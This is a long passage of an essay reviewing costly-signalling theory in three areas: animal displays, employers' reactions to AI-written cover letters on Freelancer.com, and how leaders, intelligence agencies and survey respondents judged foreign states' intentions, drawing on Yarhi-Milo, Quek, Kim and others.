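Biologists disagree about whether a signal has to burden its sender to be honest. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is believable because it is a handicap that only a high-quality male could survive. He later argued that all signals must burden the sender, and even be wasteful, to be reliable. His Handicap Principle became widely accepted after Alan Grafen published models in 1990 that he took to support it.

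Penn and Számadó reject the handicap principle. They argue that Grafen's models show males investing in display according to their means, with natural selection favouring efficient investment over waste. Later theoretical work found that the cost an honest signaller actually bears is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. A signal can also stay honest because good signallers gain more from being believed, or because others punish cheats. Penn and Számadó cite many field studies in which signals were dishonest or cost little to produce, and say there is no evidence that cost makes signals honest.

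Grafen also co-wrote the 2018 model, in which the cost to honest males can fall almost to zero if faking would be costly enough. So the two sides now agree on much of the mechanism, and both emphasize the cost a cheat would face. They disagree more about what to call it. Biernaskie and colleagues treat cost-free cues and costly handicaps as two ends of one range, whereas Penn and Számadó want to retire the Handicap Principle.

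An observer who trusts only acts that visibly hurt the actor would reject a strong cue that doesn't hurt an honest actor, and might accept a wasteful gesture that a rich and hostile actor could easily afford.

### Cover letters after AI

Galdin and Silbert studied how employers on Freelancer.com, an online job market, reacted when tailored cover letters, which they had relied on, suddenly became easy to produce. A cover letter is a signal in Jervis's sense, since applicants write it to impress. But tailoring a letter to a particular job took time, so employers could treat the tailoring as an index of effort. On 19 April 2023 the website introduced, without warning, a tool that wrote a tailored letter in one click. Only workers on its more expensive membership plans could use the tool, and employers could not see who had used it.

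In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) analysed about 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely the distinctive words in a cover letter matched those in the job description. Before the tool arrived, a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored had a 17% better chance of winning the job.

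Once the tool was available, workers used it to write about 17% of all letters. Using it improved tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written generic letters benefited most from access, so the tool narrowed the differences employers had relied on.

The link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations with applicants on this website) then fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The callback link weakened within the first month and stayed weaker throughout the study. It fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, so workers who still wrote their own letters lost part of the benefit of tailoring. Some of those workers may have used other AI systems. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the tool appeared, which may account for part of the fall.

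Cui and colleagues considered whether employers had changed their judgement. Employers gave less credit than before for tailoring at every level, which cannot be explained only by the tool pushing most letters into a range where further tailoring had never mattered much.

Employers who had hired on the website in the months before the launch reduced their reliance on tailoring by 51%, while other employers reduced theirs by 28.5%. Few employers hire there repeatedly, so bad experiences with AI-written letters probably don't explain the difference. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers knew what a normal set of applications looked like and so noticed the change more readily. An observer of states would likewise need to know how those states behaved before they knew anyone was watching.

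Employers also looked for other evidence. Across all employers, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews on the website, grew by 22%. The link between the score and final offers did not change significantly. A work history is harder to fake than a letter because it depends on what previous employers said, but relying on it puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

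Galdin and Silbert's data suggest that employers were right to give the proposals less weight. Before ChatGPT, hired workers who had sent better-tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period this link was no longer detectable, although the sample of 1,659 hires is too small to rule out a weak one. Tailoring scores varied more than before, so proposals had not all become alike. Workers who spent longer on an application still tended to do better work, but employers could no longer judge from the proposal how long a worker had spent. Employers were still paying something for better tailoring in 2024, so they may still have given it too much weight.

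The simulation in which Galdin and Silbert removed all information from proposals also shows why the most able workers lost jobs. These workers tend to need higher pay, so they do badly when applicants can compete only on price. Their visible characteristics, including reputation, don't help them much because these explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. In the simulation, average wages fell by 5% and the share of jobs that were filled fell by 1.5%.

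Cui and colleagues, by contrast, found no change in hiring, job completion or wages in the five months after the tool's launch. The two results are compatible because real employers still gave tailoring about half its former weight in callbacks. Stable total hiring also does not show that employers chose equally well, since different people may have got the jobs.

These letters showed ability and effort rather than intentions, so the percentages should not be applied to diplomacy. An employer sees the finished work and can learn what a good letter is worth, but a government may never find out what its neighbour intended. Past behaviour is also a weaker substitute when judging a state, because a state can change its aims or behave well only until it is strong, whereas a programmer seldom loses a skill overnight. The effect on honest senders is more likely to carry over to diplomacy, because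 observers who cannot tell which acts took real effort have reason to discount them all.

### When exaggeration leaves information intact

Almost every male in the model by Biernaskie and colleagues exaggerates, yet females learn exactly how good each one is. Actors also exaggerate in Frankel and Kartik's model, but observers learn less. The results differ because the males vary only in quality, so a female who knows how males behave can work out how much of a tail's length is exaggeration. If some males could grow long tails easily for reasons unrelated to quality, she would have the same problem as the observer counting divisions, because she couldn't tell how much of a tail's length was due to quality.

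How much value an index loses also depends on who is best at exaggerating. The writing tool on Freelancer.com helped the weakest writers most, which brought their letters closer to those of the strongest. A tool that helped the strongest writers most would have widened the gap and might have made the letters more informative.

An index may also stop conveying information because the range of possible actions is limited. Frankel and Kartik mentioned this variant in slides presenting their model in 2020. A peaceful state that has already withdrawn every division from its border can't withdraw more to distinguish itself from a hostile state that has done the same.

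Sometimes the observer wants to know about the exaggeration itself. In one version of the model, actors differ in how much they want a good reception, and this affects their behaviour in the same way as a difference in skill. A government that wants to know how much its neighbour values good relations could learn something from the trouble the neighbour takes to please it. Frankel and Kartik found that an observer who cares enough about how much the actor wants a good reception may do best to give the action more weight, not less. A government would find this hard to apply, because a neighbour planning a surprise attack also wants a good reception.

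Finally, an observer who can measure gaming ability can correct for it. Suppose the observer studies the roads of the two states that each kept back 12 divisions, and learns that their gaming abilities are 1 and 3. It can then give deployments a weight of 1, because it knows how much to subtract for each state. The states respond to the higher weight by exaggerating more, and with stakes of 2 they keep back 13 and 15 divisions. The observer subtracts 2 and 6 respectively, and recovers the natural figures of 11 and 9 exactly.

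## Which evidence leaders and intelligence agencies believed

Government archives show how real observers judged an adversary when a mistake could lead to war. Formal models estimate how much an act should reveal, while letters, minutes and intelligence reports give some idea of how much it persuaded observers. In a 2013 study, Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 such documents, along with interviews with former officials, to examine three cases: how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and how the United States judged the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and during Ronald Reagan's second term.

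She sorted officials' views of the adversary into three categories. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power beyond its borders. An opportunistic state would like to gain power but doesn't actively seek it, and holds back when it expects to lose a lot by trying. A status quo state wants only to keep its current relative power. She then traced when each official moved from one category to another, and what evidence the official gave for the change.

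### Three theses about what persuades observers

The behaviour thesis comes from the theory of costly signals. It holds that observers learn from acts that use up a state's resources or limit its future choices, such as joining a binding international institution, withdrawing troops from a foreign war or signing an arms control treaty, and that they ignore statements that do neither. The capabilities thesis holds that observers infer intentions from the size of the adversary's armed forces, and especially from changes in that size. Neither thesis gives a particular reason to expect a prime minister and an intelligence agency to rely on different evidence.

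Yarhi-Milo's selective attention thesis is that leaders and intelligence agencies rely on different evidence to judge an adversary's intentions. Leaders notice and believe evidence that fits their expectations and their own theories of how states behave. They also favour vivid information, which is concrete, close at hand and emotionally engaging, such as a conversation with the adversary's leader. Intelligence agencies rely on whatever they know most about, which is usually the adversary's weapons.

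Suppose an adversary signs a treaty to scrap its missiles. Under the behaviour thesis, observers would revise their view of its intentions when it signs. Under the capabilities thesis, they would wait until the missiles are gone. Under the selective attention thesis, a leader who distrusts the adversary may call the treaty a trick, a leader who has come to like its president may think it sincere, and the intelligence agency will keep judging the adversary by how many missiles it has.

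### Britain and Nazi Germany

After Germany left the League of Nations and the international disarmament talks in 1933, most British officials concluded that it wanted limited changes in central and eastern Europe and the return of some colonies. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, was more suspicious, and by mid-1934 he had decided that Hitler meant to overturn the order in eastern Europe, and soon. He cited Germany's past actions, Hitler's writings, and daily German speeches, broadcasts and teaching. In signalling theory, most of what the Germans said and wrote was cheap talk, but they had produced much of it for other Germans, and Vansittart treated it as an index of what their government wanted.

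In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. Vansittart and the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, took this as a credible sign that Germany was determined to change the status quo and would not keep its commitments. Neville Chamberlain, then a Cabinet minister, did not, and he was still unconvinced as prime minister two years later when Germany annexed Austria. He reasoned that Hitler wanted to bring all Germans into the Reich and leave other nationalities out, so seizing the whole of Czechoslovakia would not fit Hitler's policy.

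Chamberlain's reasoning was consistent. The people of the Rhineland and Austria were mostly German, so Hitler would have moved into both whether he wanted only to unite Germans or to dominate Europe. Signalling theory calls this pooling, because both types of government would have acted the same way, and Chamberlain could not infer from either move which type he faced. But the belief that Hitler's aims were limited to uniting Germans came largely from Hitler himself.

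Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, used Germany's adherence to the 1935 agreement limiting the size of its navy as his own index of its intentions. In July 1937 he wrote that he was disinclined to believe in German aggression against Britain unless Germany went back on that agreement. Hitler did not renounce it until April 1939, a month after his troops occupied Prague.

Chamberlain met Hitler three times in September 1938, when Germany was threatening to seize the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. After the first meeting he wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but also "a man who could be relied upon" once he had given his word. He told the Cabinet he had some personal influence over Hitler. Several ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary,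 came to agree with them during the crisis because Hitler had conceded nothing and was dictating terms as if he had already won a war.

In the winter of 1938–39, intelligence reports indicated that Hitler was considering an attack in the west. Halifax thought the reports agreed too closely to ignore, but Chamberlain preferred Henderson's reassurances. On 9 March 1939 Henderson wrote that Hitler, as an individual, was as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman. Six days later Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia.

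Even Chamberlain then accepted that he could not rely on Nazi assurances. Halifax pointed out that Germany had for the first time used its shock tactics to dominate non-Germans, which a Germany with limited aims would not be expected to do. Yarhi-Milo adds that Hitler had broken a personal promise to Chamberlain and humiliated him. Both explanations predict that Chamberlain would change his mind that month, and we cannot tell from the documents how much each contributed.

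Britain's Chiefs of Staff, whose reports combined the work of the three military intelligence services, judged Germany's plans mainly by its readiness for war. In 1934 they thought it too weak to risk fighting Britain. From the autumn of 1936 they realised that Germany was building towards superiority, and they began to regard its intentions as more hostile. In April 1938 they estimated that the German army would not be ready before January 1942, but Britain was at war with Germany by September 1939. Their method could suggest when a cautious government would fight, but Hitler's government was not cautious. They had some excuse for saying little about politics, since the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence.

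Britain's assessment of Nazi Germany should have been an easy case for the capabilities thesis, which holds that observers infer intentions from military capabilities, because the German army went from much weaker than Britain's to stronger within a few years. The build-up alarmed British politicians and limited what they could do, but they seldom used it as their main evidence of what Hitler wanted.

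### The Carter administration and the Soviet Union

In the late 1970s American officials agreed that Soviet military power was growing faster than America's. They estimated that by 1980 or 1981 Soviet missiles would be able to destroy about four-fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos. The Soviet Union intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980, usually covertly or at a low level.

Carter's two main foreign policy advisers disagreed about what the Soviet interventions meant. In early 1978 Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia drive out a Somali army. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had distrusted the Soviet Union before he took office, and he concluded that the Soviets were in Ethiopia because they had "a larger design in mind". Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought they were taking advantage of an opening, as great powers do. Carter grew more distrustful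 but still thought Soviet aims were opportunistic.

Brzezinski made little use of the Soviet arms build-up, although it would have strengthened his case. In February 1978 he gave Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant but left out military capabilities. A few months earlier he had told Carter that Soviet weapons programmes went beyond what deterrence required, but that the United States did not know why.

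In 1979, reports of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba caused panic in Washington. Brzezinski counted the brigade as further evidence of Soviet expansion, but Carter and Vance were not persuaded. The panic subsided when officials realised that the brigade had been there since 1962 and that they had reacted to their own discovery rather than to a change in Soviet behaviour.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's opinion of Soviet goals more, he said, than anything else the Soviets had done while he was president. He saw it as a radical departure because they had sent large numbers of their own troops into a previously nonaligned country. He also took it personally. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June and had told Congress that they had come to know each other better "as leaders and as men". When Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan government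 had invited the troops, Carter felt that Brezhnev had insulted his intelligence. Yarhi-Milo cites the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, who argued that Carter exaggerated how far the invasion was aimed at him. This is one of the biases that Jervis had described.

Secretary of State Vance saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as an aberration with a mainly defensive motive, and long afterwards he still regarded Soviet aims as opportunistic. President Carter drew the opposite conclusion, even though the invasion was among the costliest acts of the period.

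American intelligence agencies also disagreed about Soviet intentions. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the State Department's analysts thought them opportunistic, while the military agencies thought them expansionist. But all of them based their judgments on Soviet strength. Agencies that believed the Soviet Union was confident in its power expected it to become more aggressive, and agencies that thought it weaker expected more moderate aims. Their joint estimates hardly mentioned the interventions that Carter's advisers were arguing about.

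### Reagan and Gorbachev

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, did much of what signalling theory recommends for a state that wants to reassure others. In 1987 he accepted the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which required larger cuts from the Soviet Union. In February 1988 he publicly confirmed that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. Later that year he proposed competitive elections with secret ballots, term limits for officials and independent courts.

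Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had begun to reconsider their view of Soviet aims in 1987, and the start of the withdrawal and the political reforms convinced them in 1988 that those aims had changed. They saw the withdrawal as the end of the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which the Soviet Union claimed a right to use force to keep its allies communist. In May 1988 Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. So far, this evidence supports the behaviour thesis.

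But Reagan also cited evidence that required little or no sacrifice from Gorbachev. He met Gorbachev at four summits, came to regard him as a friend, and said openly that this had influenced his judgement. He also gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union. When some received exit permits, he counted this among the "real deeds" he saw from Moscow, even though Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan.

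The permits were as clear a case as any in these archives of behaviour staged for an observer. Reagan had asked for them and had good reason to think Gorbachev granted them to please him. A hostile leader who wanted concessions from Reagan could have granted them too. Reagan still did not discount them, and seems to have valued them because Gorbachev was responding to him personally.

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defence, dismissed even the actions that required the Soviet Union to give something up. He wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had given the United States exactly the missile treaty it wanted, and that neither the treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had abandoned its aggressive designs. He used ideology as his index of Soviet intentions, and as late as 2002 he maintained that Gorbachev was still a committed communist.

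The intelligence agencies also believed that Gorbachev was deceiving the West. In late 1987 they described his policy as a show of accommodation, intended to win friends in poorer countries and gain time to repair the Soviet economy. They did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned in an estimate that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, might attack western Europe without provocation.

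A hostile Soviet Union with a failing economy would also have wanted a pause in the arms race, so an arms treaty was weak evidence that its aims had changed. This reasoning applies less well to competitive elections, because a party planning to renew the struggle later had good reason to avoid them. The CIA also failed to foresee the withdrawal from Afghanistan, or Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces in eastern Europe without asking for anything in return.

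Jervis's list of biases suggested that observers would be quicker to dismiss good behaviour as a performance than bad behaviour. These cases support that only for observers who were already hostile. Weinberger was suspicious of acts that looked innocent, but Vance and Chamberlain found reasons to think alarming acts were less serious than they looked.

### Why agencies counted weapons and leaders trusted faces

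Armed forces are relatively easy to count because they occupy known bases, hold regular exercises and are too large to hide for long. Intelligence agencies can track these forces for decades, so they put most of their effort into counting them and become very good at it. They have no comparable method for learning what an adversary intends, so when a government asks, they rely on their counts, which also look scientific to the people who receive them. George Tenet, who once headed American intelligence, said it was "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

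A missile is good evidence that a state can destroy a city but weak evidence that it is aggressive, because frightened states build missiles too. The agencies' reasoning was also partly circular. Analysts had to make assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate which weapons the Soviet Union would build, and they then used those estimates as evidence of its intentions. In the 1980s they overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending, which Yarhi-Milo considers an important reason why they overstated Soviet hostility.

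Leaders met the other side in person, which gave them a source that most analysts lacked. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo said that a leader sitting across the table from another feels like an intelligence analyst, probing and sizing up the other. Psychologists have found that people give extra weight to what they see and hear for themselves. Analysts sometimes deferred to leaders' firsthand impressions too. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, recalled that when he briefed the president, he had to keep in mind that Carter had met Brezhnev and he himself had not.

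When leaders met, they paid attention to each other's tone of voice, mannerisms and mood as well as to promises. They treated manner as an index of sincerity because any liar can make a promise, while manner seems to be something a person "gives off", Goffman's term for what people convey without meaning to. This index is weak because both people at a summit know they are being watched, and politicians have usually spent years learning to control how they come across.

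Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012), in *The Personal Touch*, argued that personal impressions, alongside costly signals, are important when leaders judge whether the other side is sincere. They drew on neuroscience research into emotion and tested the idea on Chamberlain and Reagan. They also briefly described the 1961 Vienna summit, where President Kennedy's impressions of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev led him to a negative judgement.

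Chamberlain's judgement failed within six months. Reagan's turned out much better, but this doesn't prove that he was good at reading people, because Gorbachev was also withdrawing an army and giving up missiles by treaty. A president who had never met Gorbachev could have reached the same conclusion from those acts. Chamberlain had no such acts to support his impression, and several acts counted against it.

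Meetings between leaders do not reliably create trust. In *Trusting Enemies*, the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler studied three attempts by hostile leaders to build trust. Only one led to a lasting bond and an agreement, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-4*, a collection of scholarly reviews of the book.

### A past that leaders cannot restage

Three cases are too few to show how common these patterns are. In all three, a Western democracy was judging an undemocratic government, because few governments other than Western democracies have opened enough of their records. Weinberger's private papers were still classified when Yarhi-Milo wrote, so she had to rely on his memoirs and interviews. He had also left office in November 1987, before most of Gorbachev's costly acts, and it may be easier to ignore an adversary's behaviour when one no longer has to respond to it. Officials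 also write to persuade. Brzezinski wanted Carter to take a harder line, so his memos may cite the evidence he thought would move Carter rather than the evidence that had convinced Brzezinski himself.

Yarhi-Milo also did not test whether the observers were right. To do so, she would have had to establish what German and Soviet leaders thought their own intentions were.

In an unpublished conference paper, *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) used statistics to cover many more countries. He studied states that could enrich uranium or extract plutonium. The same plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so other states have to guess which their owner wants. His data pair each of these states with its neighbours and with the major powers from 1945 to 2000. His main analysis has 9,857 observations, each covering one pair in one year.

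He looked at three costly signals. A government might say publicly that it would build nuclear weapons, which invites sanctions or attack. It might join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let in inspectors. Or it might invest heavily in nuclear power, which a state that wanted only bombs would not need. He compared these signals with whether the leader had ever taken part in a rebellion against a government. People tend to think former rebels are aggressive and willing to take risks, and so expect them to want a bomb.

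Since nobody can observe beliefs directly, Fuhrmann measured how often other states started military disputes with these countries, from threats to war. In a simple comparison, all four factors were associated with how often disputes began. After he adjusted for other factors, such as military strength, distance, trade and past conflict, none of the three signals had a statistically detectable effect, but a leader's rebel past still raised the probability of a dispute by 67%.

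A leader's past as a rebel is an unusually pure index because the leader cannot alter it to mislead observers. But for the same reason, it cannot show that the leader's aims have changed. A former rebel who now wants a nuclear program only for electricity has no way to remove the suspicion of seeking weapons.

The result about signals is weaker than it first looks. Judging by the standard errors in Fuhrmann's main analysis, a public promise to build nuclear weapons might have done anything from reducing the odds of a dispute by about 20% to more than doubling them. A rebel past might have increased the odds by anywhere from about 10% to about 170%. These ranges overlap so much that the data do not show that a rebel past matters more than a promise.

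Disputes are also an indirect measure of belief. A government may be convinced that its neighbour wants a bomb and still decide that threatening it is too dangerous. Fuhrmann could no longer detect an effect of a rebel past when he looked only at pairs of established rivals. He also examined 40 cases in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. His usual rules excluded 21 of them, and the effect of a rebel past became statistically clear only when he relaxed the rules to include some of those cases. Other research has found that former rebels are more aggressive in office, so states may have been reacting partly to what these leaders did. Fuhrmann adjusted for the disputes each country had recently started, but that would miss hostile acts that fell short of a military dispute.

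### Whether prior beliefs explain the pattern

The political scientist Jonathan Mercer has argued that credibility depends on which evidence observers choose to assess and how they assess it. If he is right, a state cannot make an act credible just by sacrificing or risking more. The cases of Vance and Weinberger seem to support him, since neither man changed his mind after acts that signalling theorists would call very costly.

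A rationalist can reply that the three American officials simply started from different beliefs. Suppose they all agreed that an expansionist Soviet Union would have been three times as likely to invade Afghanistan as an opportunistic one. Bayes' rule then triples the odds each official gives to expansion. The starting beliefs in the table are invented.

| Official | Belief that Soviet aims are expansionist, before the invasion | After the invasion |
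|---|---|---|
| Vance | 10% | 25% |
| Carter | 40% | 67% |
| Brzezinski | 80% | 92% |

All three men respond to the evidence in the same way, but only Carter crosses the halfway mark between the opportunistic and expansionist views. A historian who had to give each man one of those labels would conclude that the invasion changed Carter's mind and had no effect on the other two, which is roughly what the archives show. Survey experiments in *Price of Peace* found a related split among ordinary Americans, except that the people who most needed reassurance were also less likely to change their beliefs.

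Yarhi-Milo anticipated this reply and accepts that prior beliefs matter in rational models too. The two accounts differ over observers who start with the same beliefs and the same degree of uncertainty. In a rational model, a costly signal should affect these observers equally, but under selective attention it may persuade one and not the other. She also points out that a rational observer should at least become less confident when the evidence goes against him, and that some officials apparently did not. Whether an official's confidence fell is hard to establish from documents, because officials rarely put numbers on their beliefs, and a minister who has grown less sure of his position may not admit it to his rivals.

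Prior beliefs explain less well why leaders and agencies cited different kinds of evidence. Brzezinski and the military intelligence agencies both came to regard the Soviet Union as expansionist, but he cited its interventions while they cited its missiles. A prior belief also cannot explain why Chamberlain inferred so much from Hitler's manner, unless Chamberlain also thought that a dishonest Hitler would have behaved differently in person. Rationalist theory does not rule this out, and Trager (2016) reviewed research on when costless and even inadvertent signals are informative. But if observers can differ in what they think each gesture reveals, as well as in their prior beliefs, Bayes' rule can accommodate almost any judgement after the event. Signalling theory can predict how observers will react to an action only if they agree at least roughly on how likely each kind of state is to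 take it.

Some rationalists argue that ignoring bad news can be sensible. *Motivated Reasoning in Intelligence Collection* (Mei 2025), a set of conference slides, models a state that decides how much effort to put into finding out how well it would do in a war, after which a challenger makes it a final offer. If the state is probably weak, investigating has little benefit and encourages the challenger to demand more, since a state that knows it is weak will accept a worse deal. Matt Malis, who commented on the slides at the conference, objected that the model explains how much intelligence a government collects but not how leaders treat the reports they receive. The model also concerns a state's prospects in war, so it would not explain why Chamberlain doubted reports about Hitler's plans.

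The clearest test would compare two officials who began with the same belief about an adversary and saw the same act, but the archives contain no such pair. Brzezinski and Vance disagreed about the Soviet Union before either took office, and Weinberger and Shultz already disagreed sharply about it when Gorbachev came to power.

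## Survey experiments on how people read other states

Experimenters can compare observers who start with the same beliefs and then see different acts, a comparison the archives lack. They divide people into groups at random, so that the groups hold much the same views on average, and change one detail of what each group reads. If the groups then judge a foreign state differently, the detail caused the difference. But the experiments are less realistic, because the countries are usually imaginary and most participants are ordinary Americans who will never have to decide whether an army is about to attack.

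### Threats that cost the sender something

Most of these experiments concern threats. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three experiments on sunk costs, which a sender pays at the outset and cannot recover. In two of them, one online and one in a laboratory, people played a signalling game for money. A signaller could send a threat that cost nothing or one that cost 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a receiver then decided whether to back down. Quek chose the payoffs so that, in theory, only a resolved signaller would pay for the costly threat, and a receiver who saw one should therefore believe it.

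Signallers behaved roughly as the theory predicts, since those whom Quek had randomly given high resolve were more likely to pay. Receivers did not, and were about as likely to back down whether or not the signaller had paid to prove resolve. Among those who received a free threat, 51% of the online players and 56% of the laboratory players backed down. Quek called this difference between signallers and receivers a sender-receiver gap.

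One possible reason is that the receiver's task is harder. A signaller only has to ask whether the threat is worth making, while a receiver has to imagine what a less resolved signaller would have done in the same position, which comes less naturally.

The laboratory evidence for the gap is thin. *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013), a doctoral thesis, reports the same result in sunk-cost games, where the mechanism worked for signallers but failed for receivers. Only 64 people took part in its laboratory sessions, and they had already played at least eight rounds of a different bargaining game. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect on receivers.

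A cost of 2 out of 10 may also have looked too small to matter. In December 2017 Quek tested this with 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They read that Country X, in a territorial dispute with Country Z, had threatened war if Z did not withdraw. Quek randomly varied the kind of cost the threat carried (sunk, tied-hands, installment or reducible) and its size (0, 2 or 10), on a scale that respondents knew ran from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly). Respondents rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). About 140 people saw each version.

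| Kind of cost | Average rating when the cost is 0 | When it is 2 | When it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Compared with a free threat, high sunk costs raised the rating by 0.85 points and high tied-hands costs raised it by 0.46. Installment costs raised it by 0.35, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For these three kinds of cost, a low-cost threat was no more believable than a free one, which fits the earlier finding that receivers ignored a cost of 2.

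In all three cases the low-cost threat scored slightly below the free one, which is the direction Fearon had conjectured. An observer who knows that X could have spent 10 and chose to spend 2 may conclude that X is not very determined, so a half-hearted gesture may be worse than none. Quek's data don't establish this, however, because none of the differences is statistically significant.

Reducible costs, which X recovers if it carries out the threat, raised the rating by 0.93 points when they were low and by 1.84 when they were high. Quek concluded that only this mechanism makes a low-cost signal more credible, and suggested that respondents expected X to fight to get its money back. The thesis had also found that paying part of the cost of a war in advance made a threat more believable.

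The first column of the table is a reason to doubt how special reducible costs are. All the costs in that column are zero, so the type of cost shouldn't matter and the four ratings should be nearly equal. Instead they range from 3.11 to 4.45, and this 1.34-point gap is larger than any effect of sunk, tied-hands or installment costs. With about 140 people per version, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

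The wording probably produced the gap. In the tied-hands version, respondents read that X would pay a cost of 0 if it fulfilled its threat, which some may have taken to mean that the war would cost nothing. In the reducible version, they read that X would get back a value of 0 if it fulfilled its threat, which could suggest that X had nothing to gain from fighting. Under both mechanisms in this experiment, X also faces the same losses once it is challenged, nothing if it fights and the full amount if it backs down. The ratings for the two are almost identical at high cost (4.91 and 4.95) and close at low cost (4.18 and 4.04). Reducible costs seem to do better at low cost mainly because their zero-cost version was rated so low.

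Even so, large costs did make threats more believable. Many respondents also believed a threat with no cost. In the sunk-cost version, 54% found it credible, close to the 51% and 56% who had backed down in the games.

### Judging a threat among other evidence

Quek's respondents had little to base their ratings of Country X on except the cost of its threat. Real observers also know whether a state is strong, what it did in its last crisis and how much it cares about the issue, and with that information they might give a signal little weight.

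A conjoint experiment tests this by varying many details at once. Each respondent reads short profiles of two states in a dispute, says which is more likely to stand firm, and then repeats the task with new pairs. One state might be a strong democracy that backed down last time and has now mobilised its troops, and the other a weak dictatorship that stood firm last time and has only made a speech. A computer sets each feature at random, independently of the rest, so researchers can isolate its average effect from a large number of choices. If respondents in a hypothetical study chose 58% of the states that had mobilised and 42% of those that had not, the effect of mobilising would be 16 percentage points, averaged over all combinations of the other features.

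The method also makes it hard for respondents to guess which feature the researchers care about. But some random profiles describe states that could hardly exist, and an average can hide opposite reactions to the same feature.

Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) used a conjoint experiment to study how observers judge resolve. According to Quek, they found that both sinking costs and tying hands can make a threat more credible. A costly signal can therefore affect observers even when they have other evidence to consider.

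In an earlier study, *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), the same three researchers, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, gave a survey experiment to members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to test whether people with political power read signals as the public does. Both kinds of costly signal affected how resolved a state appeared to politicians and the public alike. Receivers in Quek's games, by contrast, ignored sunk costs. The results could differ because the games used a low cost, or because they recorded what people did when money was at stake, whereas the surveys asked for an opinion.

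### Mobilising a few troops and withdrawing many

Threats are a favourable case for costly signals. The results are worse when an actor wants to look harmless, which is when it matters most whether observers dismiss designed behaviour as a performance.

Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents judged a foreign state that either mobilised or removed part of its army, and the proportion varied. Mobilising a small proportion was enough to convince them that the state was hostile, but removing even a large proportion did not convince them that it was conciliatory. Kim attributes this to negativity bias, the tendency of bad news to influence people more than good news does.

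Psychologists identified the negativity bias in many areas of life before political scientists applied it to war. Johnson and Tierney (2019), in *Bad World*, argue that it affects three stages of a conflict: leaders exaggerate threats, then gamble to avoid losses, and afterwards remember failures more readily than successes. Their main example is Germany in the First World War.

Kim's earlier dissertation, *Do Costly Signals Matter?*, found much the same pattern in four survey experiments. Respondents generally inferred intentions from costly acts as the theory predicts. Their reactions to aggressive acts fit the theory well, but they believed reassuring acts less often than it predicts.

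Some of this asymmetry could be good reasoning. Suppose that 30% of hostile states and 3% of benign ones would mobilise a tenth of their army in a given year. An observer who began at even odds should be 91% sure that a state that mobilises this way is hostile. But if hostile states can return their troops within days, a withdrawal of half the army may be no more informative than the withdrawal in the earlier example, where 60% of hostile states withdrew, and the same observer should be only 60% sure that the state is benign. In this example, even an unbiased observer should give the small mobilisation much more weight than the large withdrawal.

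To separate bias from this kind of reasoning, researchers would have to ask respondents how often they think each kind of state takes each action and check whether their conclusions follow from those estimates. Respondents' reactions to the size of the withdrawal are harder to explain without bias. A state that removes most of its army usually gives up much more of its ability to attack than one that removes a few units, so a hostile state should be less willing to make the larger withdrawal. A respondent who found neither withdrawal convincing must either have thought that the troops could return very easily or have given the size too little weight.

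A government that trusts a hostile neighbour may lose a war, while one that distrusts a peaceful neighbour may only waste money, so it is reasonable to keep some troops at the border after a reassuring act. This difference in consequences justifies caution, but it does not make the neighbour any more likely to be hostile. Kim's respondents were judging what the act revealed rather than how to respond to it.

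### Reassurance played for money

In a survey, nobody can say how much an imaginary state's gesture should have counted, because there is no way to know whether the state really is benign. A laboratory game solves this problem because the experimenters decide who is benign. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them Purdue University undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game of reassurance.

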